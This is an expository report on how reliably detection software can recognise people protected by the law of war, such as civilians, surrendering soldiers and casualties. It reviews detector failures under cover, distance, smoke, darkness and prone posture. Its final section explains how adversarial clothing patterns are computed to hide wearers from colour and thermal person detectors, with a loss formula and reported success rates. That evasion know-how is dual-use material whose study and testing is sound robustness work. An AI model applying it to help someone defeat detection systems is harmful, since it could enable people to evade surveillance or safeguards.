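# How reliably can machines recognise people who must not be attacked, when others try to deceive them?

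## Who must be spared, and what would a machine have to see?

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its basic rule on targeting, called distinction, is that attackers may aim only at combatants and at military objectives such as tanks, radars or ammunition stores, never at civilians. The law also protects soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer fight, including prisoners and the badly wounded. People used to apply these rules by looking through gunsights and binoculars, and later at drone screens, and judging who was who. Cameras, heat sensors and trained software now do part of the looking.

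Some of this software only advises a person, who then decides, but an autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. This definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation in Geneva that promotes the law of war. The weapon strikes when sensor data match a target profile, a general description such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC reports that militaries mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, but are widening the range of targets. When the targets are people, or people may be near them, lives can depend on whether the software recognises a protected person. Here, that term means anyone whom an attacker may not target at that moment, though the Geneva Conventions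 also use it in narrower senses.

There are almost no public battlefield tests of whether machines can recognise people who must not be attacked. Most of the evidence comes from city streets, laboratories and rescue work, and it is unclear how far each result would hold in a war.

### The people nobody may attack

The most detailed rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty on wars between states whose text the ICRC publishes. Some military powers have not joined it, including the United States, which signed but never ratified it. However, the ICRC counts its core protections as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions of 1949 sets out a shorter list of minimum rules for civil wars. Open Casebook's *Law of Non-International Armed Conflict* reprints that article, which covers people taking no active part in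 the hostilities, including soldiers who have laid down their arms.

The Protocol defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces. Article 51 protects them "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", for example by firing on troops, so the same person can become a lawful target and regain protection within a day. Where one side is not a state, lawful targets also include members of an organised armed group who have a continuous combat function, as the British campaign organisation Article 36 explains in *Targeting People* (2019).

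Army medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces, but Article 43 excludes them from its definition of combatants. They keep their protection unless they step outside their role to harm the enemy. They do not lose it just by carrying a weapon. Medical personnel aboard a medical aircraft, for instance, may carry light arms to defend themselves and their patients.

Then there are persons *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises as being in that state, and also on anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. It gives three cases:

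- the person is "in the power of an adverse Party", as a prisoner is;
- the person "clearly expresses an intention to surrender";
- the person is unconscious, or wounds or sickness have otherwise incapacitated them, so that they cannot defend themselves.

A proviso applies to all three. Protection lasts only while the person "abstains from any hostile act and does not attempt to escape".

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to kill or wound a combatant who has surrendered, according to a legal note on surrender from DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance. In a legal commentary that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, Michael Cottier explains that soldiers who lay down their arms do not become prisoners of war until the enemy has them in its power, and that the ban on attacking them protects them until then. A drone is most likely to encounter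 surrendering soldiers during this interval, when they have put down their weapons but no captor is nearby.

The words "should be recognized" stop an attacker from escaping the rule by not looking. They imply a comparison with what a reasonable attacker would have noticed in the same circumstances. That comparison is harder to make when no human is watching and the weapon's camera is too coarse to resolve a pair of hands. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must judge, when activating the weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful, whoever sets it off.

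Two further rules deal with uncertainty. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. How reliable a machine would have to be to meet that duty is disputed. The presumption in Article 50 covers only civilian status, and Article 41 has no equivalent for a soldier who may or may not be surrendering.

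### Which of these conditions leaves a trace

Some categories of protected people depend on membership of a group, others on conduct, physical condition or intent.

| Person | What their status depends on | What a camera might record | Who may look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Membership: outside the armed forces | Ordinary clothes, no weapon in view | A fighter in ordinary clothes |
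| Civilian taking a direct part (unprotected for that time) | Conduct and its purpose | Handling or moving weapons | A civilian handling weapons for private reasons |
| Medic or chaplain | Membership and role | An emblem, a stretcher | A soldier carrying a comrade |
| Prisoner | Being in the enemy's power | Guards close by | A mixed group of soldiers |
| Surrendering soldier | Intention, clearly expressed | Raised hands, a dropped rifle | A soldier about to shoulder a weapon |
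| Wounded soldier | Physical condition | Lying still, erratic movement | A soldier lying in ambush |

Of these entries, only the emblem was designed to be recognised at a distance, and most protected people do not wear it. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a weapon would have to identify these people by their situation, for example as wounded, surrendering or unarmed.

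Weapons and uniforms are limited evidence of who may be attacked. Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack, but accepts that in some conflicts they cannot. They must then carry their arms openly only during the engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it. Civil defence workers, who fight fires and dig people out of rubble, may carry light weapons to keep order or defend themselves. The advocacy group Article 36 concludes that detecting a firearm, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures and location, would not be enough to make its carrier a valid target. Article 42 forbids attacks on anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress, for as long as the descent lasts, but does not extend that protection to airborne troops. Both appear as a figure under a parachute, and only the aircraft in distress, which may be out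 of frame by then, distinguishes them.

### From an image to a decision

Suppose a soldier behind a low wall drops a rifle and raises both hands while a small drone films from above. If the image is 1,000 pixels wide and covers 50 metres of ground, each pixel covers five centimetres, so the soldier's shoulders span about ten pixels and a forearm about two. Heat cameras work in the dark, but their resolution is limited and they do not register colour as the eye does. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, warn that a coloured marking such as the red cross may not stand out to a pilot who relies on an infrared sensor. Hinck and colleagues give rough ranges of kilometres for optical and thermal cameras but only about 100 metres for recognising predefined signs, so a weapon could detect a person from much farther away than it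 could recognise an armband.

A person detector then draws a box around each region of the grid that resembles the people in its training images, and gives the box a confidence score. The designer sets a threshold, and the program discards every box that scores below it, so later stages never receive those boxes.

Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that the software treats them as one person. This matters because a still picture of someone with raised hands doesn't show what they did before. Devitt and colleagues suggest detecting surrender as a change of state, in which a person holds a gun, discards it and then stands with hands in the air, apart from the gun on the ground. If the soldier ducks behind the wall for a second and the tracker counts a new person when the head reappears, the software no longer links the soldier to the dropped rifle.

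A pose estimator marks the joints (shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees) and connects them into a stick figure, estimating the positions of any joints hidden by the wall. A behaviour classifier then assigns the moving figure, or the image itself, a label such as "walking" or "hands raised", again with a score.

The decision rule comes last and turns the label into an action. Hinck and colleagues, who work at institutions of the German armed forces, propose a classifier with two possible outputs, protective sign or none. A positive result would either prompt an operator to consider aborting or make the weapon abort and disarm on its own. They report no test results. The drone videos they suggest for training show both wounded soldiers and soldiers in hiding, whom the classifier would have to tell apart.

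Another option is for the system to recognise combatants and leave everyone else alone. One version would put radio tags on all portable weapons, and a person without a tag would count as protected. This fits the presumption of civilian status better than a rule of "strike unless you see a sign of protection". But it would need every manufacturer and every army, including the enemy's, to cooperate, and a tag on a rifle would not reveal that its owner had just been shot.

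None of these stages outputs a legal category. The label is "hands raised", and somebody decided beforehand, while writing the decision rule or annotating the training images, that raised hands amount to surrender. Article 36 uses the term "proxy indicators" for the contours and gestures that stand in for legal categories.

### Counting the errors

Researchers score each stage against images in which human annotators have marked the right answers. Suppose the drone's images show 20 people. The detector draws 18 boxes, 15 on people and 3 on rocks. Recall, the share of real cases found, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the other 25%. Precision, the share of boxes that are right, is 15 out of 18, or 83%.

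Six of the 20 people have their hands raised, and the detector found five of them. The classifier labels four of those five correctly, a recall of 80%. It also wrongly labels one of the ten other people the detector found as "hands raised". The false positive rate, the share of cases outside a category that the system wrongly puts into it, is therefore 10%. Over the whole chain, the system found and correctly labelled four of the six people with raised hands, or 67%, which is lower than the recall of either stage. A behaviour classifier will look better than this when it is tested only on people who have already been located.

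A detector's box counts as "on" a person only if it overlaps enough with the box an annotator drew. The tester divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and commonly requires at least 0.5. For a distant person 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, a box of the right size that sits three pixels too far to one side scores 140/260, or 0.54, and passes. At four pixels it scores 120/280, or 0.43, and the person counts as missed. The same four-pixel error would hardly affect the score for someone 100 pixels wide. Published miss rates for tiny figures therefore include some cases where the software detected a person but placed the box badly, which would have been good enough for holding fire.

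Average precision summarises a detector's performance as one number from 0 to 100%. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision averages the precision over all levels of recall. It is useful for ranking models, but it does not show how many people a detector misses at the one threshold a weapon would use. Two detectors with the same average precision can miss different numbers of people at that threshold.

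### One detector, two jobs

A military can use the same detector to select targets or to notice people it must spare, but errors have opposite consequences in the two jobs. If the detector misses a person while selecting targets, that person is not selected, though a strike on someone nearby may still hit them. If it misses a person who must be spared, the strike goes ahead despite that person's presence. A false alarm in target selection can lead to an attack on a civilian or an object such as a rock, whereas a false alarm in the protective job calls off a lawful attack. Whether a reported recall of 90% is good or bad news for a civilian therefore depends on which job the detector is doing.

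Devitt and colleagues argue for using recognition software to protect people, an approach they call "Protective AI". They describe a trial in which a detector marked a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands in the air, away from a rifle. These example frames show that such detections are possible, but not how often they happen. To support their case, they cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, in which most of the harm came from human error. Attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. Software that can only call a halt would catch some of these mistakes, and they reason that when it fails, nobody is worse off than before.

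That reasoning holds as long as the humans keep looking as hard as they did without the software. The safeguard weakens if an operator starts to treat the absence of a warning as clearance to attack. Article 36 raises a related worry that people in a zone where an autonomous weapon operates may end up having to show that they are not targets, when the law puts the burden on the attacker. There is also a military drawback, because an enemy who learns which signals stop an attack has a reason to fake them.

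### Four sources of failure

Recognition can fail because the view is poor. Smoke, darkness, distance, a wall or a bad angle removes information before any software runs. Better sensors or a closer approach can restore some of it. Peacetime evidence applies best to this kind of failure, since fog and walls obstruct sensors in the same way during war.

Deliberate deception poses a different problem, because the people doing it adapt to the attacker's countermeasures. Article 37 allows ruses such as camouflage and decoys, but prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to believe that one is legally protected with intent to betray that belief. Its examples include feigned surrender, feigned wounds and feigned civilian status. For a machine, lawful ruses may matter as much as perfidy, since a soldier who has hidden well from enemy detectors stays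 hidden from them after being wounded. The ICRC adds hacking and spoofing (feeding a sensor or classifier a false signal), and observes that such interference is not present to the same degree in peacetime. Tests on an ordinary street therefore measure accuracy with almost no such interference.

A model may also have to classify people who differ from those in its training data, for example in skin tone, age, dress, wheelchair use or local ways of carrying loads. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the data in use distribution shift. Suitable training images can reduce it, if somebody can collect them before the war. Unequal results can also come from the categories a system uses. Article 36 recalls the criticism of "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern and whose identities the attackers did not know. The categories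 used in those strikes weakened the protection of civilian men of military age.

Finally, a person's legal category may be unclear even when the picture is perfect. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a paper on civilians who use AI in cyber operations, argues that distinction becomes less reliable wherever the same conduct could plausibly count as direct or indirect participation. States also disagree about what some signs of surrender mean. Sometimes the deciding fact is outside the image. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The footage could be identical whether the thief means to sell them for private gain, which is an ordinary crime and leaves the thief protected, or to help the other side, which is direct participation in hostilities and allows soldiers to shoot.

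## How well do detectors find people who are hidden, distant or lying down?

If the detector misses a soldier, no later stage can label that soldier as surrendering or wounded. Walls, distance, smoke and darkness all cause misses, even when nobody is trying to fool the software. Misses also happen when people are lying on the ground, as many badly wounded people are.

### Why partial cover causes misses

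A detector learns which combinations of shapes go with a person, such as a head above shoulders and a torso above legs. When a low wall hides the legs, less of the pattern is visible and the detector's confidence score falls. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that hiding any joint, from the ankle to the nose, raised the miss rate of pedestrian detectors. The detectors were also more likely to miss people who stood with their legs together, as a surrendering soldier might.

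Detectors can also miss people who are close together. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box that overlaps it too much. This removes duplicates, but it can also delete the box around a second person just behind the first. Suppose two soldiers each fill a box 40 pixels wide, and the one behind stands 10 pixels to the side. The boxes share 30 of the 50 pixels of width that they cover together, an overlap of 0.6. A program that deletes boxes with an overlap above 0.5 would keep only one soldier's box. A medic bending over a casualty creates a similar overlap. The remaining box may be enough to call off a strike on that spot, but if the casualty's box is the one deleted, the software can't label the casualty as "wounded".

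According to *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), when only a person's head is visible, a detector may give "person" a high score but place the box badly. It then keeps that box because of its high score and deletes better ones.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) lists scores for six detectors from 2018 to 2020 on CityPersons, a standard set of street photographs. The detectors missed 6 to 7% of people who were at least 90% visible, and 47 to 53% of people who were less than 65% visible. These figures are averages over settings that allow few or many false alarms. Developers usually quote the score for a "reasonable" subset, which leaves out everyone who is more than 35% hidden, as a soldier behind a chest-high wall would be.

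Newer detectors still miss many hidden people. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector tested on the driving dataset KITTI missed 3% of visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones. The two datasets define heavy cover differently, so the lower figure does not prove progress. Wang and colleagues compared 17 detectors on CityPersons, and none found more than 54% of the people. Their totals mix visible and hidden people, and they shrank the images to 640 by 640 pixels, so lost detail may account for some of the misses. Larger models helped little. One YOLO detector found 54% of people, compared with 51% for the smallest model in its series, which had nearly four times fewer parameters. RT-DETR, a design that works without the clean-up step, found 53%.

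### The same person from 30 and 90 metres

Even in plain view, a person farther from the camera fills fewer pixels, so the image holds less information about them. For *NOMAD*, Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang (2023) filmed 100 actors from a drone at distances of 10 to 90 metres while they walked, lay down and hid behind obstacles. *Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024) reports that each pixel covers about 12.7 millimetres of ground at 30 metres. Seen from above at that distance, a person lying in the open, 1.7 metres long and half a metre wide, fills about 134 by 39 pixels, or 5,200. At 90 metres each pixel covers three times the width, so the same person fills a ninth as many pixels. That is about 45 by 13, or 580, and only 290 of those show the person if a bush hides half of the body.

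Many programs then shrink the picture to save computing time. The *NOMAD* frames are 5,472 pixels wide. When they are shrunk to a width of 640, a common setting, the person at 90 metres is about five pixels long and less than two wide. Programs can avoid this loss by cutting the frame into tiles and processing each one at full resolution, but this takes more time and battery power, which are limited on a small drone. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) needed 20 tiles for each frame of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels.

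People often appear this small in rescue footage. In the sea-rescue videos used in *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026), half of the 835 people in the test images count as "small", meaning their bounding boxes cover less area than a 32-by-32-pixel square.

Three ready-made detectors lost accuracy steeply on the *NOMAD* images as distance and cover increased, perhaps because they had learned mostly from pictures taken at ground level. For the 2024 study, Russell Bernal and colleagues trained a detector on *NOMAD*'s drone images, but still judged its performance "too poor" when less than half of the body was visible and the drone was more than 10 metres away. That detector, RetinaNet, is an older design, so a current one might do better. Human searchers also did worse as distance and cover increased, although they knew that every picture contained a person. A detector's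 miss in such an image therefore does not show that a human observer would have spared the person.

### Smoke, dust and dusk

Vinaykumar and Kamasani, two high-school students, added simulated smoke, dust, rain and darkness to real drone photographs and ran three detectors on them. One of their datasets, SARD, shows actors playing injured or lost people. They set the confidence threshold on clear images and kept it for the degraded ones, as an operator would on a real flight.

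In clear daylight, the detectors found 88 to 89% of the people in SARD. They found only 30 to 39% in the heaviest smoke, which let through about a quarter of the light, and 5 to 16% in dust of almost the same density. In heavy rain, they still found at least 78%. Military smoke screens are meant to block the view far more completely than the smoke tested here, so the smoke results probably understate the problem in battle.

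Darkness reduced recall the most. Recall on SARD fell to between 18% and 42% with a third of the original light, and no detector found anyone with 4.5% of it, which is comparable to dim dusk. The simulation is somewhat harsh, because a real camera can partly compensate by lengthening its exposure. But one of the detectors also found only 2 of the 759 people in 300 real night images taken by drones over cities. Vinaykumar and Kamasani had no daytime pictures of the same places for comparison, so unfamiliar streets, rather than darkness, may explain some of those misses. Retraining on artificially darkened pictures raised recall in the darkest simulation from zero to between 6% and 19%, but the retrained detector still found only 4 of the 759 people in the real night images.

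An operator gets no sign of these failures, because the screen looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has missed everyone. If a weapon holds fire only when its detector reports a person, that safeguard fails without warning when the detector misses people in the dark. Vinaykumar and Kamasani propose measuring light levels with an onboard sensor, so that the system can alert operators when its detector is no longer reliable.

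### Camouflage made for human eyes

Camouflage uniforms, nets and leaves reduce the contrast between a person and the background. They were designed to fool human observers, whereas computed patterns target a particular model. Public evidence on how often detectors miss camouflaged people is thin, because most research on camouflage concerns animals. According to *Camouflaged Object Detection with Feature Grafting and Distractor Aware* (2023), artificial camouflage made up less than 10% of one standard collection of 2,500 images. The paper's new collection came mostly from internet searches for terms such as "military camouflage" and "ghillie suit", a suit that imitates foliage. Pictures found this way tend to show people whom the photographer had already spotted, so they provide little evidence about wounded soldiers who had hidden successfully.

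### People on the ground

Most detectors are trained on street scenes, where nearly everyone is upright. *Casualty Detection from 3D Point Cloud Data* (2018) noted that existing methods suited people standing or in another normal pose, and that there was too little data on bodies in disaster scenes to train better ones.

Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026), in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, provide the most direct comparison of postures. They recorded people walking, standing, sitting and lying, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. They used a fixed rig with a colour camera, a heat camera and a laser scanner, which measures distances by timing reflected light. They trained ten detectors to place a three-dimensional box around each person between 5 and 30 metres away. The table gives average precision in percent for three of the ten. For the last column, they removed every lying person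 from the training data.

| Detector and its sensors | Walking | Standing | Lying | Lying, if absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (laser) | 62.5 | 21.9 | 23.8 | 0.1 |
| BEVFusion (laser, colour) | 62.6 | 32.3 | 22.3 | 0.2 |
| PaintFusion (laser, colour, heat) | 68.0 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 0.2 |

The ten detectors scored from 41 to 71% on walking people and from 2 to 24% on lying people. They also scored far lower on standing people than on walking ones, so posture cannot explain the whole gap. The overlap rule probably also contributes, because a lying body may be only 30 centimetres high. A box of the right size that sits 12 centimetres too high then overlaps the true one by 18/42, or 0.43, and fails. For a standing person 170 centimetres tall, the same error leaves an overlap of 0.87. As with tiny figures, some of the apparent misses may therefore be detections with badly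 placed boxes. The scores measure average precision rather than recall, so a score of 24% does not mean that the detector found 24% of the people.

When the training data included no people lying down, no detector scored above 0.3% on them, whatever its design or sensors (last column). Yet PaintFusion's overall score fell only from 65.4% to 62.4%, and another detector's rose slightly. A buyer who saw only the overall score would have no reason to suspect that the system was almost useless for detecting people on the ground.

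Buried people are even harder to detect. A person 5 to 10 metres away reflected 135 laser points on average, but a person 25 to 30 metres away reflected only nine. Rubble covering half of the body would reduce those nine to four or five. Kramer and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than five points, so their test largely leaves out the people who are hardest to detect.

Lying down may even make a person easier to detect from the air. A standing person seen from straight above shows little more than a head and shoulders, perhaps 0.15 square metres, while the same person lying flat shows about 0.85. The recall of 88 to 89% on SARD, in which actors play injured or lost people, suggests that detectors can find casualties from a drone in clear light if they have trained on similar scenes, but that figure is not broken down by posture. *UAV-Enhanced Combination to Application* (2024) describes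 a larger dataset of disaster scenes with partly hidden people in many poses, but its annotations do not record the poses, so recall for prone and upright people cannot be compared. How lying down affects a drone's miss rate therefore remains unknown from these datasets.

Recording real casualties to train detectors is difficult and raises ethical problems. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) are developing a drone system to help medics judge which soldiers need treatment first. Instead of real casualties, they filmed healthy cadets acting out head and arm injuries, limping and collapsing. The cadets also wore chest sensors that transmitted their heart and breathing rates, which an attacker would not have for enemy wounded. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) likewise describes robots that search for casualties in a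 staged disaster. Actors can reproduce a posture, but probably not the burns, torn clothing, blood and dirt that change how a wounded person looks. Finding a motionless body also does not establish that the person is incapacitated in the legal sense.

### What heat cameras and repeated looks recover

A heat camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) explains that people often stand out strongly against natural backgrounds in its images, especially in poor light. In one system that Kramer and colleagues tested, replacing the colour camera with a heat camera raised average precision from 43.7% to 52.2%. Adding heat data to a stronger system that already had colour and laser data raised it only from 60.5% to 60.7%.

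Combining sensors helped most consistently in PaintFusion, which beat the average of the four laser-only detectors by 17 to 23 percentage points at every distance. This gain did not extend to people lying down, so the extra sensors did not make up for whatever the models had failed to learn about them. The best score for people lying down, 23.8%, came from a laser-only detector, and adding heat data to the stronger system lowered its score for them from 22.3% to 19.3%.

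The physics of heat cameras also implies some blind spots. The cameras rely on differences in apparent temperature, so a person on sun-warmed rock or sand can fade into the background. A thick blanket can hide a person because its outer surface stays close to air temperature. A foil rescue blanket gives off little infrared and mostly reflects the radiation around it, so first aid against cold can hide a casualty from the camera. A body cooling from exposure or after death gradually comes to match the ground. The datasets above do not measure how often these conditions defeat a detector. Kramer and colleagues also did not record people in fog, dust or smoke, where a heat camera might be most useful.

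Combining views from several positions can reveal people under trees. *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020) describes a drone that takes many heat images while flying over a forest. Software aligns the images at ground level and merges them, so that a warm body on the ground stays in place while the branches above it blur away. A detector then searches the merged image. It reached a recall of 93% and a precision of 96% in forests where single heat images were generally of little use. Merging the images before detection also worked better than merging the detections from single images. The method suits motionless casualties, since a running person would blur like the branches. The drone also needs time to fly the whole pattern before anyone decides whether to attack.

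Ordinary video also gives a detector repeated chances to find someone. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a person in half of all frames would miss the same person in ten consecutive frames only about once in a thousand cases. Real misses are not independent, because a wall that hides someone's legs in one frame usually hides them in the next. Russell Bernal and colleagues therefore suggest that when a sighting is uncertain, the drone should descend or move to get a better view. This is sensible in a rescue, but armed soldiers may shoot down a drone that descends over them.

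### Military tests

*Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations* (Clark, 2021), published by the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports one of the few field tests of military software for recognising people. Clark tested the software, SPOTR, on video from a small drone at a scout camp in Virginia. It had to find three people, two of whom carried imitation rifles. The table shows how many it found.

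| Distance | Gravel field | Around buildings | Grass and brush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 25 m | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 m | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 35 m | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The software had to detect at least 90% of people at 300 metres in daylight. Even at 20 metres, detection worsened when people moved from open grass into brush, and shadows also reduced it. A summary table in the thesis, however, reports 90% detection in brush at 25 metres. The software recognised the rifles only from 10 to 15 metres away. With three people, each miss changes the result by 33 percentage points, so the exact distances are unreliable, but the shortfall against 300 metres is too large to be chance.

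The software's engineers told Clark that accurate detection needs roughly 25 to 35 pixels per metre. The *NOMAD* camera provides about 26 at a distance of 90 metres, but only 8 at 300. To meet the requirement at 300 metres, it would need a lens three to four times as strong, which would show a narrower strip of ground. Computing power was also a limit, since restricting SPOTR to a processor small enough for the drone cut its detection range nearly in half in a simulation.

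*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test from a European defence project. Eight families of publicly available detectors had to mark people and vehicles in 3,316 images from military sites in France and Norway, some with snow, rain or trees in the way. All the ready-made versions reached an average precision of at least 58% on large images of people, but no model exceeded 10% on small objects seen from the air. This version of the measure averages over increasingly strict requirements for box placement, which penalises small figures in particular. Liezenga and colleagues accept that a looser standard might have been more relevant to operations.

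The same study gives some idea of how well civilian results carry over to military images. Additional training on drone pictures of Chinese cities improved the detectors' scores on aerial images, in one case from 17.5% to 27.1% under a looser overlap rule, but lowered their scores on ground-level images. A shared viewpoint evidently helps even when the scenes differ. YOLOv8l, one of the ready-made detectors, has a published score of 52.9% on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, but scored 13.4% on the military images. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in their categories as well as their difficulty. Distance and cover reduce accuracy both on streets and on military ranges, but a high score on a civilian benchmark is weak evidence that a detector will find people in the field. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images remains crucial.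 They scored people as a single category, so their results do not show whether the detectors missed people lying down more often than people on their feet.

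## Can clothing be designed to hide a person from a detector?

Researchers can compute a clothing pattern that makes a particular detector miss the wearer, even though a human would still notice them. They call this an adversarial pattern and measure its attack success rate, the share of test images in which the detector misses the person. In real-world tests for *AdvTiles* (2026), clothing with an adversarial camouflage pattern had an attack success rate above 90% from most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The tests used footage of pedestrians, so they do not show how well ordinary camouflage works in a forest.

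### How researchers compute a pattern

To hide someone, a pattern must push the score of every box around them below the detector's confidence threshold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, and Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, both search for such a pattern by making a single number as small as possible. In simplified form, that number is:

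L(p) = E[ maxⱼ sⱼ(T(x, p)) ] + λ · R(p)

- **T(x, p)** is a simulated picture of a person wearing the pattern p in front of a background x. The simulation picks the camera angle, lighting and position at random, and shifts the pattern slightly, as happens when clothes move.
- **sⱼ** is the detector's person score for box j, and **maxⱼ** picks the highest of these scores. One box above the threshold gives the person away, so the search always works on the box most likely to survive. The thermal study counts only boxes that overlap the wearer, because the background may contain other people.
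- **E** is the average over many random pictures. Suppose one pattern gives a highest score of 0.1 from the front and 0.9 from the side, while another gives 0.4 from both. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second hides its wearer from both directions. Its average is 0.4 and the other's is 0.5, so the search prefers it.
- **R(p)** is a penalty for patterns that would be hard to turn into real clothes, for example because neighbouring points differ too sharply. The number **λ** sets how much the penalty counts.

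The search adapts the method used to train detectors. In training, a computer calculates how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would affect its errors, and adjusts those numbers. In the search, the computer leaves the model fixed and adjusts the pattern. Each search took Zhu, Huang and colleagues about six hours. The calculation requires a copy of the detector, or at least of a similar one.

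### From a printed board to a whole outfit

In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé produced the first printable pattern designed to hide people from detectors, on a board held in front of the body. Other researchers then printed the pattern on T-shirts, which still worked mainly from the front. *PBCAT* (2025) describes how repeating textures that cover a whole garment and work from several angles came next, followed by textures that resemble ordinary camouflage.

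Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested how well a whole outfit can hide a person from detectors. On simulated figures dressed in a random texture, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector design, reached an average precision of 88.52%. With a texture optimised to evade detection, its average precision fell to 0.03%. For FCOS, a detector with a different design, the figure fell from 63.67% to 0.05%. Bright or unusual clothing cannot explain these drops, because the random texture did so little to prevent detection.

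They then had the texture printed and tailored into a shirt and trousers, and filmed two actors turning on the spot. One outfit reached an attack success rate of about 96.1% against Faster R-CNN, and at least 64.84% against each of nine versions of the detector with added defences. The defences worked best when the actors stood sideways, probably because the camera captured less of the pattern. From the front, the success rate stayed above 80% against every defence.

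These figures come from a small test with two actors, both in their twenties and at least 178 centimetres tall. The published rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each was calculated from 128 video frames. The researchers had full access to the detector and shrank every image to 416 by 416 pixels. They filmed the main test from four metres away. A drone may first detect a person from much farther away, when the shoulders span only about ten pixels and most of the pattern's detail is lost.

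A pattern designed for street-level cameras might also fail when seen from above. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) therefore optimised clothing for raised surveillance cameras. It also favoured patterns that kept working over many consecutive frames, so that analysing more frames would help a detector less. In real-world tests, the clothing had a success rate of 74.8% against a YOLOv5 detector and lowered its average confidence from 84% to 39%.

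### Hiding from heat cameras

Printed colours do little to hide a person from a heat camera, so Zhu, Huang and colleagues designed clothing with areas that look cool in the thermal image and optimised their arrangement. Eight volunteers wore the clothing while turning on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera, and the researchers ran the YOLOv9 detector on 6,000 images. The table shows how often the detector missed the volunteers.

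| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Cool areas placed at random | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Cool areas in the optimised arrangement | 80.11% | 76.85% |

Most of the effect comes from how the areas are arranged, since the same number of areas of the same size were far less effective when placed randomly. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, clothing that blocked body heat everywhere had only a weak effect, presumably because a uniformly cool body still has the outline of a person.

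The clothing kept working in fog, with a success rate of 74.58%, but lost much of its effect beyond eight metres. It also works less well above about 30°C, when the cool areas approach body temperature. The researchers counted a person as found only if the detector's score reached 0.7. At a lower threshold, the detector would have found more of the wearers.

Clothing can hide a person from systems that use both a colour camera and a heat camera, although a pattern made for one camera does not normally affect the other. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) optimised clothing against both at once. They tested it on detectors that merge the two images at the start, midway through processing or at the end, and on separate detectors for each camera. In simulation, the clothing hid its wearer in 99.6%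 of cases on average. With five volunteers filmed from 2 to 15 metres away, indoors and outdoors, the average was 71.0%, ranging from 61.2% to 79.2% across detectors. The same detectors missed people in ordinary clothes in 9.4% to 19.6% of cases, so some of the successes would have happened without the pattern.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a garment that looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer activates its pattern. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, they report real-world success above 80% when filming it with a drone's camera in places such as a street, a room and a shopping mall. In their simulations, the pattern succeeded in only 38% to 54% of cases on one standard set of colour photographs. Success rates are normally lower in real-world tests than in simulations, as they were in the previous study, so hiding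 the wearer was probably easier in the filmed scenes. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, also combined colour and heat and reached 72% to 86% on images of pedestrians in poor light, but only in simulation.

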